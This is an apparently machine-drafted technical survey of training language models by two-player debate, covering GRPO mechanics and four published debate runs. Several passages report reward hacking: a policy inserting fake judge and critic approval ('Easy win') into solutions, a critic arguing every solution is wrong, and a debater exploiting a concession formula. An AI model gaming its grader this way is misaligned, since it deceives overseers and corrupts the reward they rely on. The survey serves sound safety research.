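# Training language models by two-player debate in reinforcement learning systems built for one policy

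## What debate training needs and what a single-policy system provides

Debate training uses reinforcement learning to train language models. Two players, each a language model, dispute the answer to a question. The proposer gives the disputed answer, and the critic argues against it or assesses it. A judge, usually a third model, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and the verdict becomes the reward the players learn from. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples text from a model, scores it, and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. The model whose weights change is called the policy.

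Debate training is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, but no such program exists for the summary of a long document or for open-ended research. Developers therefore often have another language model do the grading, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the policy learns to exploit the grader's systematic errors, a problem that gets worse when the grader is weaker than the policy. Debate adds an opponent, whose objections the judge sees before reaching a verdict. This opponent is difficult to add to most reinforcement learning systems for language models, because they have room for only one policy, which writes one response to a prompt and gets one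 reward for it.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate training in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. The authors wanted to train the agents by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, as successful Go and chess programs had done. Because they expected human time to run short, they suggested using a model to predict human verdicts for most debates. Kenton and colleagues use a language model as the only judge.

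Debate is attractive because the judge does not have to be able to solve the problem alone. A novice at Go cannot tell whether an opening move by a strong program is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the other side and the game continues to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

Irving and colleagues make the point more precisely with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They model the judge as a fast (polynomial-time) procedure $H$ that accepts or rejects. If a single agent supplies an answer $x$ to a question $q$ and $H$ checks it, the solvable problems have the form "there is an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ accepts". These problems make up the class NP. Ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning corresponds to this class in their analogy, because the agent may find answers that the judge could not find,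 but the judge must be able to recognise a good one. Adding an opponent changes the form to "there is an $x$ such that for every reply $y$, $H(q,x,y)$ accepts", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play covers PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Their example of counting primes shows how this works. The question is how many primes lie below $2^n$, where $n is too large for anyone to check every number. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together determine the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and the critic names it. The proposer splits that half in the same way, the critic again names the false part, and after about $n$ rounds a single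 number remains. The judge tests that number for primality and otherwise only adds and subtracts, yet a false total loses against a competent critic.

It is much less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies, and rest the proposal on what they regard as an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The results also assume optimal play, and a trained model does not play optimally. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses part of this problem. One player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability. The paper gives conditions under which the player with the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But training may not find a good strategy even if one exists.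 Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn honesty, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise it, and then lose to an agent that has gone back to lying. They also note that a proposer much stronger than its critic may be able to lie without being exposed, and suggest using the same weights for both players so that their abilities match.

The experiment in the 2018 paper trained no debaters, so it does not settle these matters. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small image classifier, does not. The players commit to different labels and take turns revealing one pixel each. Given six random pixels, the judge identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players choose the six pixels, the honest player wins 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures are 48.2% and 85.2%. The players chose their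 moves by tree search with full access to the judge, so the result approximates what perfect debaters could achieve with a weak judge. It is not evidence about whether gradient updates would produce such debaters.

The experiment also assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. In the proposal itself, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Some later protocols kept the assigned sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, each debater receives a statement to defend over three rounds and a prompt that forbids it to concede. In training, a proposer that chooses its own answer can raise its reward by answering correctly, whereas a player with an assigned side can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively for that side.

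### Debate at answer time

The phrase "multi-agent debate" more often refers to a method in which several models, or several copies of one model, exchange answers and criticisms before settling on a reply, without changing any model's weights. Researchers have tried this for translation, factual accuracy, mathematical reasoning and evaluating text. Kenton and colleagues cite Huang and others, who found that on reasoning tasks such debate did no better than a majority vote among the same number of responses.

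That finding is a fair objection to using debate to get better answers from a fixed model, but not to debate training, where the exchange exists to produce a reward. Irving and colleagues note that after training the model can state its answer without a debate. Answer-time debate also requires extra computation on every query, while debate training generates its transcripts once, before anyone uses the model.

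### One step of the ordinary loop

The reward in ordinary training may come from several places. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, distinguish human feedback, usually by way of a model of human preferences, from AI feedback and from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output. The loop around the reward is much the same in all of these cases. Its aim is to maximise

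$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\,r(q,y)\,\big].$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$ is the probability that it generates response $y$ given prompt $q$. Prompts are drawn from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$. The reward $r(q,y)$ is a single number, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and responses.

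To increase $J$, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average reward fastest. The policy-gradient expression is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(q,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\,\big],\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}).$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient with respect to the weights. A response has $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Moving the weights in the direction of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$ makes the response more probable. This gradient is multiplied by the advantage, $r(q,y)-b$, so the update makes the response more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

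The number $b$ is the reference value. It can be anything that does not depend on the response. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$ is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its comparison of recent algorithms on this identity. A well-chosen $b$ makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

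An older and still common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), obtains the reference value from a second network that predicts the reward. The literature calls this network a critic, though it has nothing to do with the critic in a debate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it, since it is typically about as large as the policy and costs memory to match. Its replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to the same prompt, scores each, and uses their average as the reference value. In its simplest form the advantage of response $i$ and the resulting update are

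$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. In practice the trainer averages the update over a batch of prompts.

Suppose $G=4$ and only one response is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of $-0.25$. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. If all four responses had failed, or all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

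Using the group mean as $b$ does no harm, even though it includes $r_i$ and so seems to break the rule about $b$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that $A_i$ equals $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage measured against the mean reward of the *other* responses, and the learning rate can absorb the constant. The original GRPO also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes that division and a term that depends on response length, leaving reward minus group mean. Most implementations also penalize drift from the starting model and clip how far one update can move the probabilities. In the DeepSeekMath run the clip had no effect, because the policy took a single step on each batch of samples.

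The training set for that run held about 144,000 mathematics questions, and the policy generated 64 responses to each question it was given. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the same company used GRPO again for a much larger model.

The loop's simplicity depends on several restrictions. The system trains one policy, with one set of weights. Each rollout (a complete sampled episode, from question to reward) contains one trained response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the departures from classical reinforcement learning, since a prompt and a completion make up the whole episode and the completion does not determine the next prompt. Each episode yields one scalar reward, which depends only on the prompt and the response, so the same response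 to the same prompt has the same expected score in week one of training as in week three. The rollouts in a group are independent draws from the same policy, so the trainer can compare them. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this setting a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

### The record of a three-turn debate

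Kenton and colleagues ran a three-turn debate in which the proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic replies, and the proposer answers the critique. The judge then votes eight times, and the proposer's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. For each debate, a training system has to store roughly the following:

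| Part of the record | Author and what it has read | Reward | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution $y_1$ | Proposer, after the question | $r$ | The reward depends only on the prompt and the response |
| Critique $y_2$ | Critic, after the question and the solution | $1-r$ | One policy; one scalar reward |
| Rebuttal $y_3$ | Proposer, after the question, solution and critique | $r$ | One trained response per rollout |
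| Verdict | Judge, after the question and the visible text of all three turns | none | Independent samples: one verdict scores three responses |

If an ordinary trainer treats the entire transcript as one long response with reward $r$, the critique does the most damage. Whenever the proposer wins by more than the group average, the update makes every token in the transcript more probable, including the tokens of the failed critique, so the critic learns to lose. Adding the two players' rewards together is no better, because the sum is 1 in every debate. Every advantage is then zero, and neither player learns anything.

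What the game calls for is two updates in opposite directions. Write $\theta_P$ and $\theta_C$ for the weights of the proposer and the critic, and $J(\theta_P,\theta_C)$ for the average of $r$ when they play each other. Then

$$\theta_P\leftarrow\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}J,\qquad \theta_C\leftarrow\theta_C-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_C}J.$$

The proposer is trained to increase $J$ and the critic to decrease it. If both players share one set of weights, as in the runs by Kenton and colleagues, both terms update the same parameters and only the role prompt distinguishes the players. The software still trains one model, but its assumption of a single objective no longer holds. In general, the combined update does not steadily increase any quantity, and a flat reward curve may mean that both players have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same pace.

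The trouble with the solution is less visible. Its expected reward is an average over whatever the critic and the proposer write afterwards,

$$R(q,y_1)=\mathbb{E}_{y_2,\,y_3}\big[\,r(q,y_1,y_2,y_3)\,\big],$$

and that average shifts whenever either player's weights do. Randomness alone would be tolerable, since an AI judge is already noisy in RLAIF and more votes reduce the noise. Drift is another matter. A solution with a subtle gap may earn 0.9 against a critic that has not learned to find such gaps and 0.3 a few hundred updates later, though neither the question nor the solution has changed. This is of course what debate is for, but it means that a reward from early in training is not comparable with one from late in training.

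A group of four independent debates on one question contains four different solutions, so each critique addresses a different text. Comparing the critiques therefore mixes the quality of each critique with the weakness of the solution it targets. The update is still correct on average, by the same argument as before, but noisier than necessary. Kenton and colleagues instead hold the earlier turns fixed and sample several responses at one chosen turn, so all the responses being compared follow the same text.

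The table does not show that each player in these runs reasons privately before it writes its visible turn. Neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning, so the critic's prompt is not the raw text that the proposer generated. To compute $\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid\cdot)$ correctly, the system has to store, for every turn, exactly what the player had read before writing it, which a flat sequence of tokens cannot do.

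### What tool-use training has already relaxed

Several of these difficulties are not peculiar to debate. A model that learns to search the web or run code also writes, reads something it did not write, and writes again, with a reward that may arrive only at the end. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, a framework for this kind of training, store each step as a separate record: what the policy observed, what it wrote, what came back, the reward for the step, and the next observation. If $k$ numbers all the tokens in an episode, their loss function amounts to

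$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k}m_k\,A_k\,\log\pi_\theta(w_k\mid c_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the $k$-th token, $A_k$ is its advantage, and $c_k$ is its context, meaning the observation at that step and whatever the policy has already written in reply to it. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for tokens that belong to the policy's own action and 0 for everything else. A search result can therefore influence what the policy writes next without the update treating it as the policy's own words. Put a critique where the search result was, and the same mask serves a proposer.

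The step record also handles private reasoning, because Cheng and colleagues let the environment build each observation by its own rule, which may drop or summarise earlier material. They also warn against storing conversations as plain text and retokenising them for training, since the new tokens may differ from the ones the model produced and shift the boundaries between speakers. In a debate transcript, an error at a boundary could attribute one player's text to its opponent.

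The group comparison can also be applied to more than single responses. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) applies it to the total reward of whole multi-turn trajectories. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies it to alternative next steps from the same intermediate state, which is close to what a group of critiques needs. With a small open model, Qwen3-4B, Cheng and colleagues report that GRPO raised success on familiar household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld to 81.3%, compared with 7.1% for the same framework's training-free baseline. However, that experiment has only one learner, and the environment does not compete against it.

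If the critic's weights are frozen, debate fits a single-policy system completely. The critic and judge become parts of the environment, and the proposer has a tool-use task in which one tool, the critic, argues against it. Debate no longer fits once the critic also learns, because training changes the critic in ways that lower the proposer's reward. An ordinary tool such as a search engine does not return worse results because the agent has become good at using them.

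Existing systems for training several language models together more often train them as teammates than as opponents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, classifies 84 works on such systems and related topics and finds ten with a shared reward and four with a debate reward. Zhang cautions that these counts describe a curated selection, not the whole field. As an example of training opponents, Kenton and colleagues point to SPIRAL, a framework in which language models train by self-play on zero-sum games. The rules of those games determine the winner, whereas debate relies on a judge that can make mistakes, and both learners are under pressure to find out how to cause them.

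## Debate training runs published so far

Four runs serve as reference designs for debate training. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the first, whose players were based on Anthropic's Claude 2. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the second, which used a small open model. Both runs used models that are long out of date, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The other two runs date from 2026. Kenton and colleagues carried out one at Google DeepMind. The other, which they discuss as concurrent work, trained the open model Qwen3 on competition mathematics.

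| Run | Players | Judge | Questions | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Fine-tuned Claude 2 | Fine-tuned Claude 2, which also learns | Long passages (QuALITY) | PPO |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, then frozen | Harder QuALITY questions | Preference optimisation |
| Qwen run | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | Competition problems (MATH) | Policy gradient with group means |
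| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen | Harder competition problems | Proprietary algorithm |

The two earlier runs assigned each player a side, and their main measure was how often the judge picked the correct answer. If that rate rises, debates have become more informative for the judge, but the policy may not have become better at the task. In the 2026 runs, the proposer chooses its own answer, and the main measure is how often that answer is right, which shows whether the policy has improved at the task.

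### Claude 2 as debater and judge

Radhakrishnan used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and reduced the choices to two per question. The debater could read the passage, but the judge saw only the arguments. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that researchers use set-ups like this because it is hard to devise repeatable tests of whether a non-expert can supervise an expert. A judge who hasn't read the passage stands in for the non-expert, and a debater who has read it stands in for the expert.

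One model argued for both choices, and neither argument responded to the other. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan used only opening statements. A text-matching check marked the quotations that came from the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those.

This format made the training simple. Each argument is a single response to a single prompt, so an ordinary PPO system can treat one debate as two separate episodes, and only the rewards connect them. Write $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the judge's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probabilities of the two choices. The rewards were

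$$r_A=\ell_A-\ell_B,\qquad r_B=\ell_B-\ell_A.$$

If the judge assigns choice A three times the probability of choice B, the argument for A earns $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ and the argument for B earns $-1.1$. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents a version in which a human judge's stated confidence replaces the logits. Radhakrishnan at first added a score from a model of human preferences, but further experiments gave similar results without it.

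Supervised updates on some of the 1,586 training questions also trained the judge to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. The run therefore needed known answers, which debate training is supposed to do without. The plan was to train the judge on a task with known answers, freeze it, and then continue training only the debater on a new task.

In Radhakrishnan's work, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge did learn something about reading debates. Arnesen and colleagues later wrote that this work failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy, a claim that needs some qualification given these results. Radhakrishnan did not find a strong relation between judge accuracy and debater skill.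 Later checkpoints of the debater beat earlier ones, but a given judge was not clearly more accurate when two copies of a strong debater met than when two copies of a weak one did.

When the judge is frozen, the relation between debater skill and judge accuracy matters because any improvement has to come from the debaters. Radhakrishnan found no such relation and attributed this to the models' limited ability. The lack of rebuttals may also have contributed, because a more skilful debater argues better for the false answer as well as the true one, and neither side can point out flaws in the other's case. The judge was much less accurate when the two debaters differed in skill, although this affected the fully trained judge less than its earlier versions.

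In initial experiments with an untrained judge, the debater also learned to open its argument for the wrong choice by conceding that the right one might appear correct at first glance, a formula the judge favored. Training the judge in parallel fixed this. The three later runs all freeze the judge during debate training, so they can't use this fix.

### Preference optimisation with a small model

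Arnesen and colleagues kept the hidden passage and the assigned sides, but let the players answer each other. Both players wrote an opening speech, read each other's, and then wrote a second speech at the same time.

They avoided PPO because they found direct preference optimisation (DPO) easier to implement and tune. DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same context. Standard DPO records only which of the two is better, whereas Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the margin, since their judge reports a probability. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate $x$, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that continue from them. The method compares a target preference $P$ with the preference $P_\theta$ that the policy's own probabilities imply:

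$$P=\sigma\big(\gamma(r_0-r_1)\big),\qquad P_\theta=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to that model. Training moves $P_\theta$ towards $P$, with a small extra term that favours the better speech. With their setting of $\gamma=7$, confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of about 0.80, while 0.61 and 0.60 give about 0.52, so a very small difference in confidence barely changes the weights.

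Training on a fixed file of preference pairs suits a team without a multi-player system, because all the debating happens before the weights change. The players debate, the judge scores the results, and the trainer processes the pairs like any other preference data. The drawback is that the opponent goes out of date as soon as training begins. Arnesen and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the process once. Each of the two rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The second round trained on both sets, starting again from the same initial model, which had already learned the debate format from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

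For comparison, the team trained another copy of the model to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent, which they call consultancy. It resembles single-player judge training, except that the model defends a wrong answer half the time. An off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge still agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. With that judge, consultancy would have been too easy for debate to beat, so the team first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

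Debate training raised the debater's win rate against the other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, though the judge had never trained on this model's debates. Consultancy training also produced a more persuasive model, but the judge became no more accurate. The debate training run was the first to show judge accuracy rising with debater skill, a relation that had been missing in 2023.

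Rebuttal probably had little to do with it, though. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of single consultancies. When it read two consultancies for opposite answers side by side, it was right 75% of the time, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Showing the judge both sides therefore accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap. One-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, were also no worse than two-turn ones. If this held generally, there would be little reason to build a system for multi-turn debate, since an ordinary trainer can handle independent opening statements.

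Training against an opponent changed what the model learned. The final debater quoted almost twice as much of the passage as the initial one, while the consultant became repetitive. Debaters that persuaded the training judge also persuaded GPT-4o, which was not used as a judge in training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so much of the consultants' skill seems to have been habits that worked on the training judge in particular. Arnesen and colleagues caution that these results concern reading comprehension, and that hiding a text from the judge may be a poor model of a judge who reasons less well than the players.

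### Letting the proposer choose its answer

The Qwen run had neither the hidden text nor the assigned sides. The proposer solved a competition problem from the harder levels of MATH, the critic responded, and the judge assessed the solution. One debate format had a single critique, and the other added a rebuttal and a closing statement from the critic. Debate training was compared with single-player judge training and verifiable-reward training by the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems.

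With the weak Llama judge, both debate formats produced higher accuracy than the single-player condition but lower accuracy than verifiable-reward training. With Qwen3 itself as the judge, the accuracy curves were close together. That judge could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, so debate had little to add. These results come from one random seed, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than the single-player ones. The results are evidence that the method can work, but not a reliable estimate of how well it works.

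In the longer format, the judge also became less accurate during training. It rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic learned to argue that every solution was wrong. The proposer still kept improving, probably because the reference value fell along with the scores. If the critic lowers every score in a group by the same amount, the advantages don't change, so the proposer can keep learning as long as correct solutions still score somewhat higher than incorrect ones.

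Kenton and colleagues object that the starting model had already almost mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions to them. They think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened it artificially. If so, part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to work within the limit.

### The Google DeepMind run

Kenton and colleagues chose problems that left more room for improvement, from a proprietary collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their judge, Flash Lite, solves 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so for most of the run a weaker model is judging a stronger one. The critic may write at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct. Reference answers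 are used to measure progress, but they enter the reward only in the verifiable-reward condition.

In single-player judge training, the judge's approval rose throughout while accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to include favourable remarks written as if they came from the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's own written evaluation shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

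One transcript from late in this condition concerns a secretary's in-tray. During the day the boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the pile in order, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question asks for the number of possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer reasons that any subset of letters 1 to 7 may remain, that letter 9 then arrives and goes first, and that the answer is therefore $2^7=128$. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is

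$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The solution then describes "Bob" finding no flaws and a judge finding the logic clean and ending its review with "Easy win". The real judge goes through the same steps and accepts the answer.

Accuracy took longer to peak under debate and then stayed near its peak. The proposer still took shortcuts late in training, but did not use the exploits seen in the single-player condition. In one debate 65% of the way through training, it found the minimum of an expression by using a boundary value that no positive numbers can attain. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the objection and ruled against the proposer, though some other critiques were weaker.

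The peak accuracies on validation problems were 72.63% for single-player judge training, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for verifiable-reward training. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

This 45% is a ratio of two small differences, and the denominator depends on a single verifiable-reward run. If the true value for that run were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The advantage over single-player training is somewhat better supported, but it comes from pooled runs. The three single-player runs differ only in their random seed, while the four debate runs also differ in the critic's word limit or prompt. Kenton and colleagues report that the debate runs were similar enough to justify pooling them.

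The researchers give a probability of 99.87% that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because they treat every sampled answer as independent, when answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The reported probability corresponds to a difference of about three standard errors. If the correlation reduced the effective number of samples to a quarter, the difference would shrink to one and a half standard errors and the probability to about 93%. The researchers also compare each run at its best step, which they selected using the same validation answers. This may favour debate slightly, because its accuracy stays level for longer and so more of its steps could score highest by chance.

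Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. This seems right, because nobody can identify the best checkpoint without reference answers, so a high but brief peak is of little use.

### A missing control

Part of that stability may come from slower training rather than from debate itself. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solution. They cite both as reasons why debate takes longer to reach its peak, but they report no single-player run at the lower rate.

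Judge exploitation may depend on how far the weights have moved rather than on the number of steps. If so, at a quarter of the learning rate, the impersonation that reached 90% of solutions 30% of the way through the run would not reach that level until 120%, after the run had ended. The smaller share of the batch would delay it further. This estimate is crude because weights do not move in a straight line, but it shows that a slower single-player run might also have looked stable throughout.

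Slower learning does not easily explain the whole difference between the two runs. A slowed copy of the single-player run should reach the same peak, but debate peaked higher. Debate was also no longer improving when training stopped. Its accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the steps, and matches between checkpoints suggest that both players had largely stopped improving by that point. However, a lower learning rate can itself produce a higher peak because each update adds less noise. A longer single-player run at the lower rate, which requires no debate setup, would help to settle whether the learning rate explains the higher peak.

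### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The same uncertainty affects the most interesting secondary experiment. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared single-player training, debate with one critique, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal from the proposer. Agreement between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers held up best with the rebuttal and worst with no critic, and validation accuracy followed the same order. The rebuttal had brought no advantage with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate under the normal judge.

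The trainer picks one turn at random for each problem and learns only from that turn, so the solution gets half of the training in the two-turn format and a third in the three-turn format. The more robust formats are therefore also the ones that train the solution more slowly, but slower training alone seems unlikely to explain why accuracy under a crippled judge came so close to the level that the normal judge supports. More likely, the rebuttal gave the judge information it could use. Replies made almost no difference in the 2024 run, but the players are far more capable now, and a reply can answer a mathematical objection.

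### Other findings from the same experiments

Kenton and colleagues also tried prompting the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Accuracy began much lower, and some early solutions revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised accuracy to about its usual peak, with or without a critic, and accuracy again stayed closer to that peak with debate. They explain that the proposer can win more easily by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. However, a prompt is a mild test, because a model that had acquired a hidden aim during earlier training might not give it up so readily.

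In another experiment, the team used only a fifth of the training problems. As expected, verifiable-reward training then did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller in single-player judge training, because the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, removing most of the exploitable questions from a training set may not help much, since a model could learn to exploit the judge from the few that remain.

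Two remedies that used less compute and no critic failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited the judge even faster than in ordinary single-player training. Accuracy peaked lower and later fell further when the proposer had to write short numbered steps. These results somewhat strengthen the case for an opponent, although the team tested each remedy in only one form.

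Nobody knows why debate levels off below verifiable-reward training. In another experiment, the team trained a critic on solutions from a frozen proposer, with the correct answers available. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended instead on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. One possible reason is that the critic can often recognise an error but cannot get the judge to accept it. If so, a better critic would not close the gap without a better judge.

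All of these results concern mathematics, where an objection usually has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of judgement. But their task may also understate what debate can do, because only the final answer counts. A judge that finds a faulty step still has to work out whether the answer is wrong, which can mean solving the problem from scratch. If the reasoning itself counted, one clear error might be enough to decide the debate.

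### What laboratories have said about adoption

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both presented debate as research in progress. Radhakrishnan concluded in 2023 that the protocol was probably promising enough for Anthropic to pursue the rest of its agenda, and named the shortage of tasks and data as the main bottleneck. In a blog post about their run, Kenton and colleagues say they expect laboratories to use current models to grade the training of their successors, and they see debate as a way to keep those grades accurate. They plan to continue with tasks that have no automatic check, but do not mention whether Google DeepMind trains any released model with debate.

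*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds a research agenda around the gaps in the method. Besides debate itself, it calls for good human input, a guarantee that training explores the strategies it needs to find, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments so complicated that even a capable opponent cannot find the flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reviews the published runs, still describes judge exploitation as an open challenge.

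No frontier laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that debate is absent from its production training, or explained why. The closest thing to an explanation is the list of drawbacks Kenton and colleagues give for their own run. Debate needed more training steps than the single-player condition, and it made the software more complex and the training harder to manage. If the two roles share weights, they may interfere with each other's learning, while separate weights would double the memory the models use.

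## Choosing which players learn and whose weights they use

A developer can train one model to play both debate roles, train a separate model for each role, or train only the proposer and keep the critic's weights fixed. The developer can also record debates first and train on the recordings afterwards. This choice largely determines how much of a single-policy system has to change.

### Four ways to assign the weights

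Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, a paper on training teams of language models, use a notation that covers the first three options. A function $\sigma$ assigns each role $i$ to a set of weights $m$. If $D_i$ is the data from role $i$, the training batch for weights $m$ is

$$\mathcal{B}_m=\bigcup_{i:\,\sigma(i)=m}D_i.$$

With shared weights, $\sigma$ maps the proposer and the critic to the same $m$, and one batch contains both players' turns. With separate weights, the trainer uses two batches and makes two updates. With a frozen critic, the trainer keeps the proposer's turns and discards the critic's.

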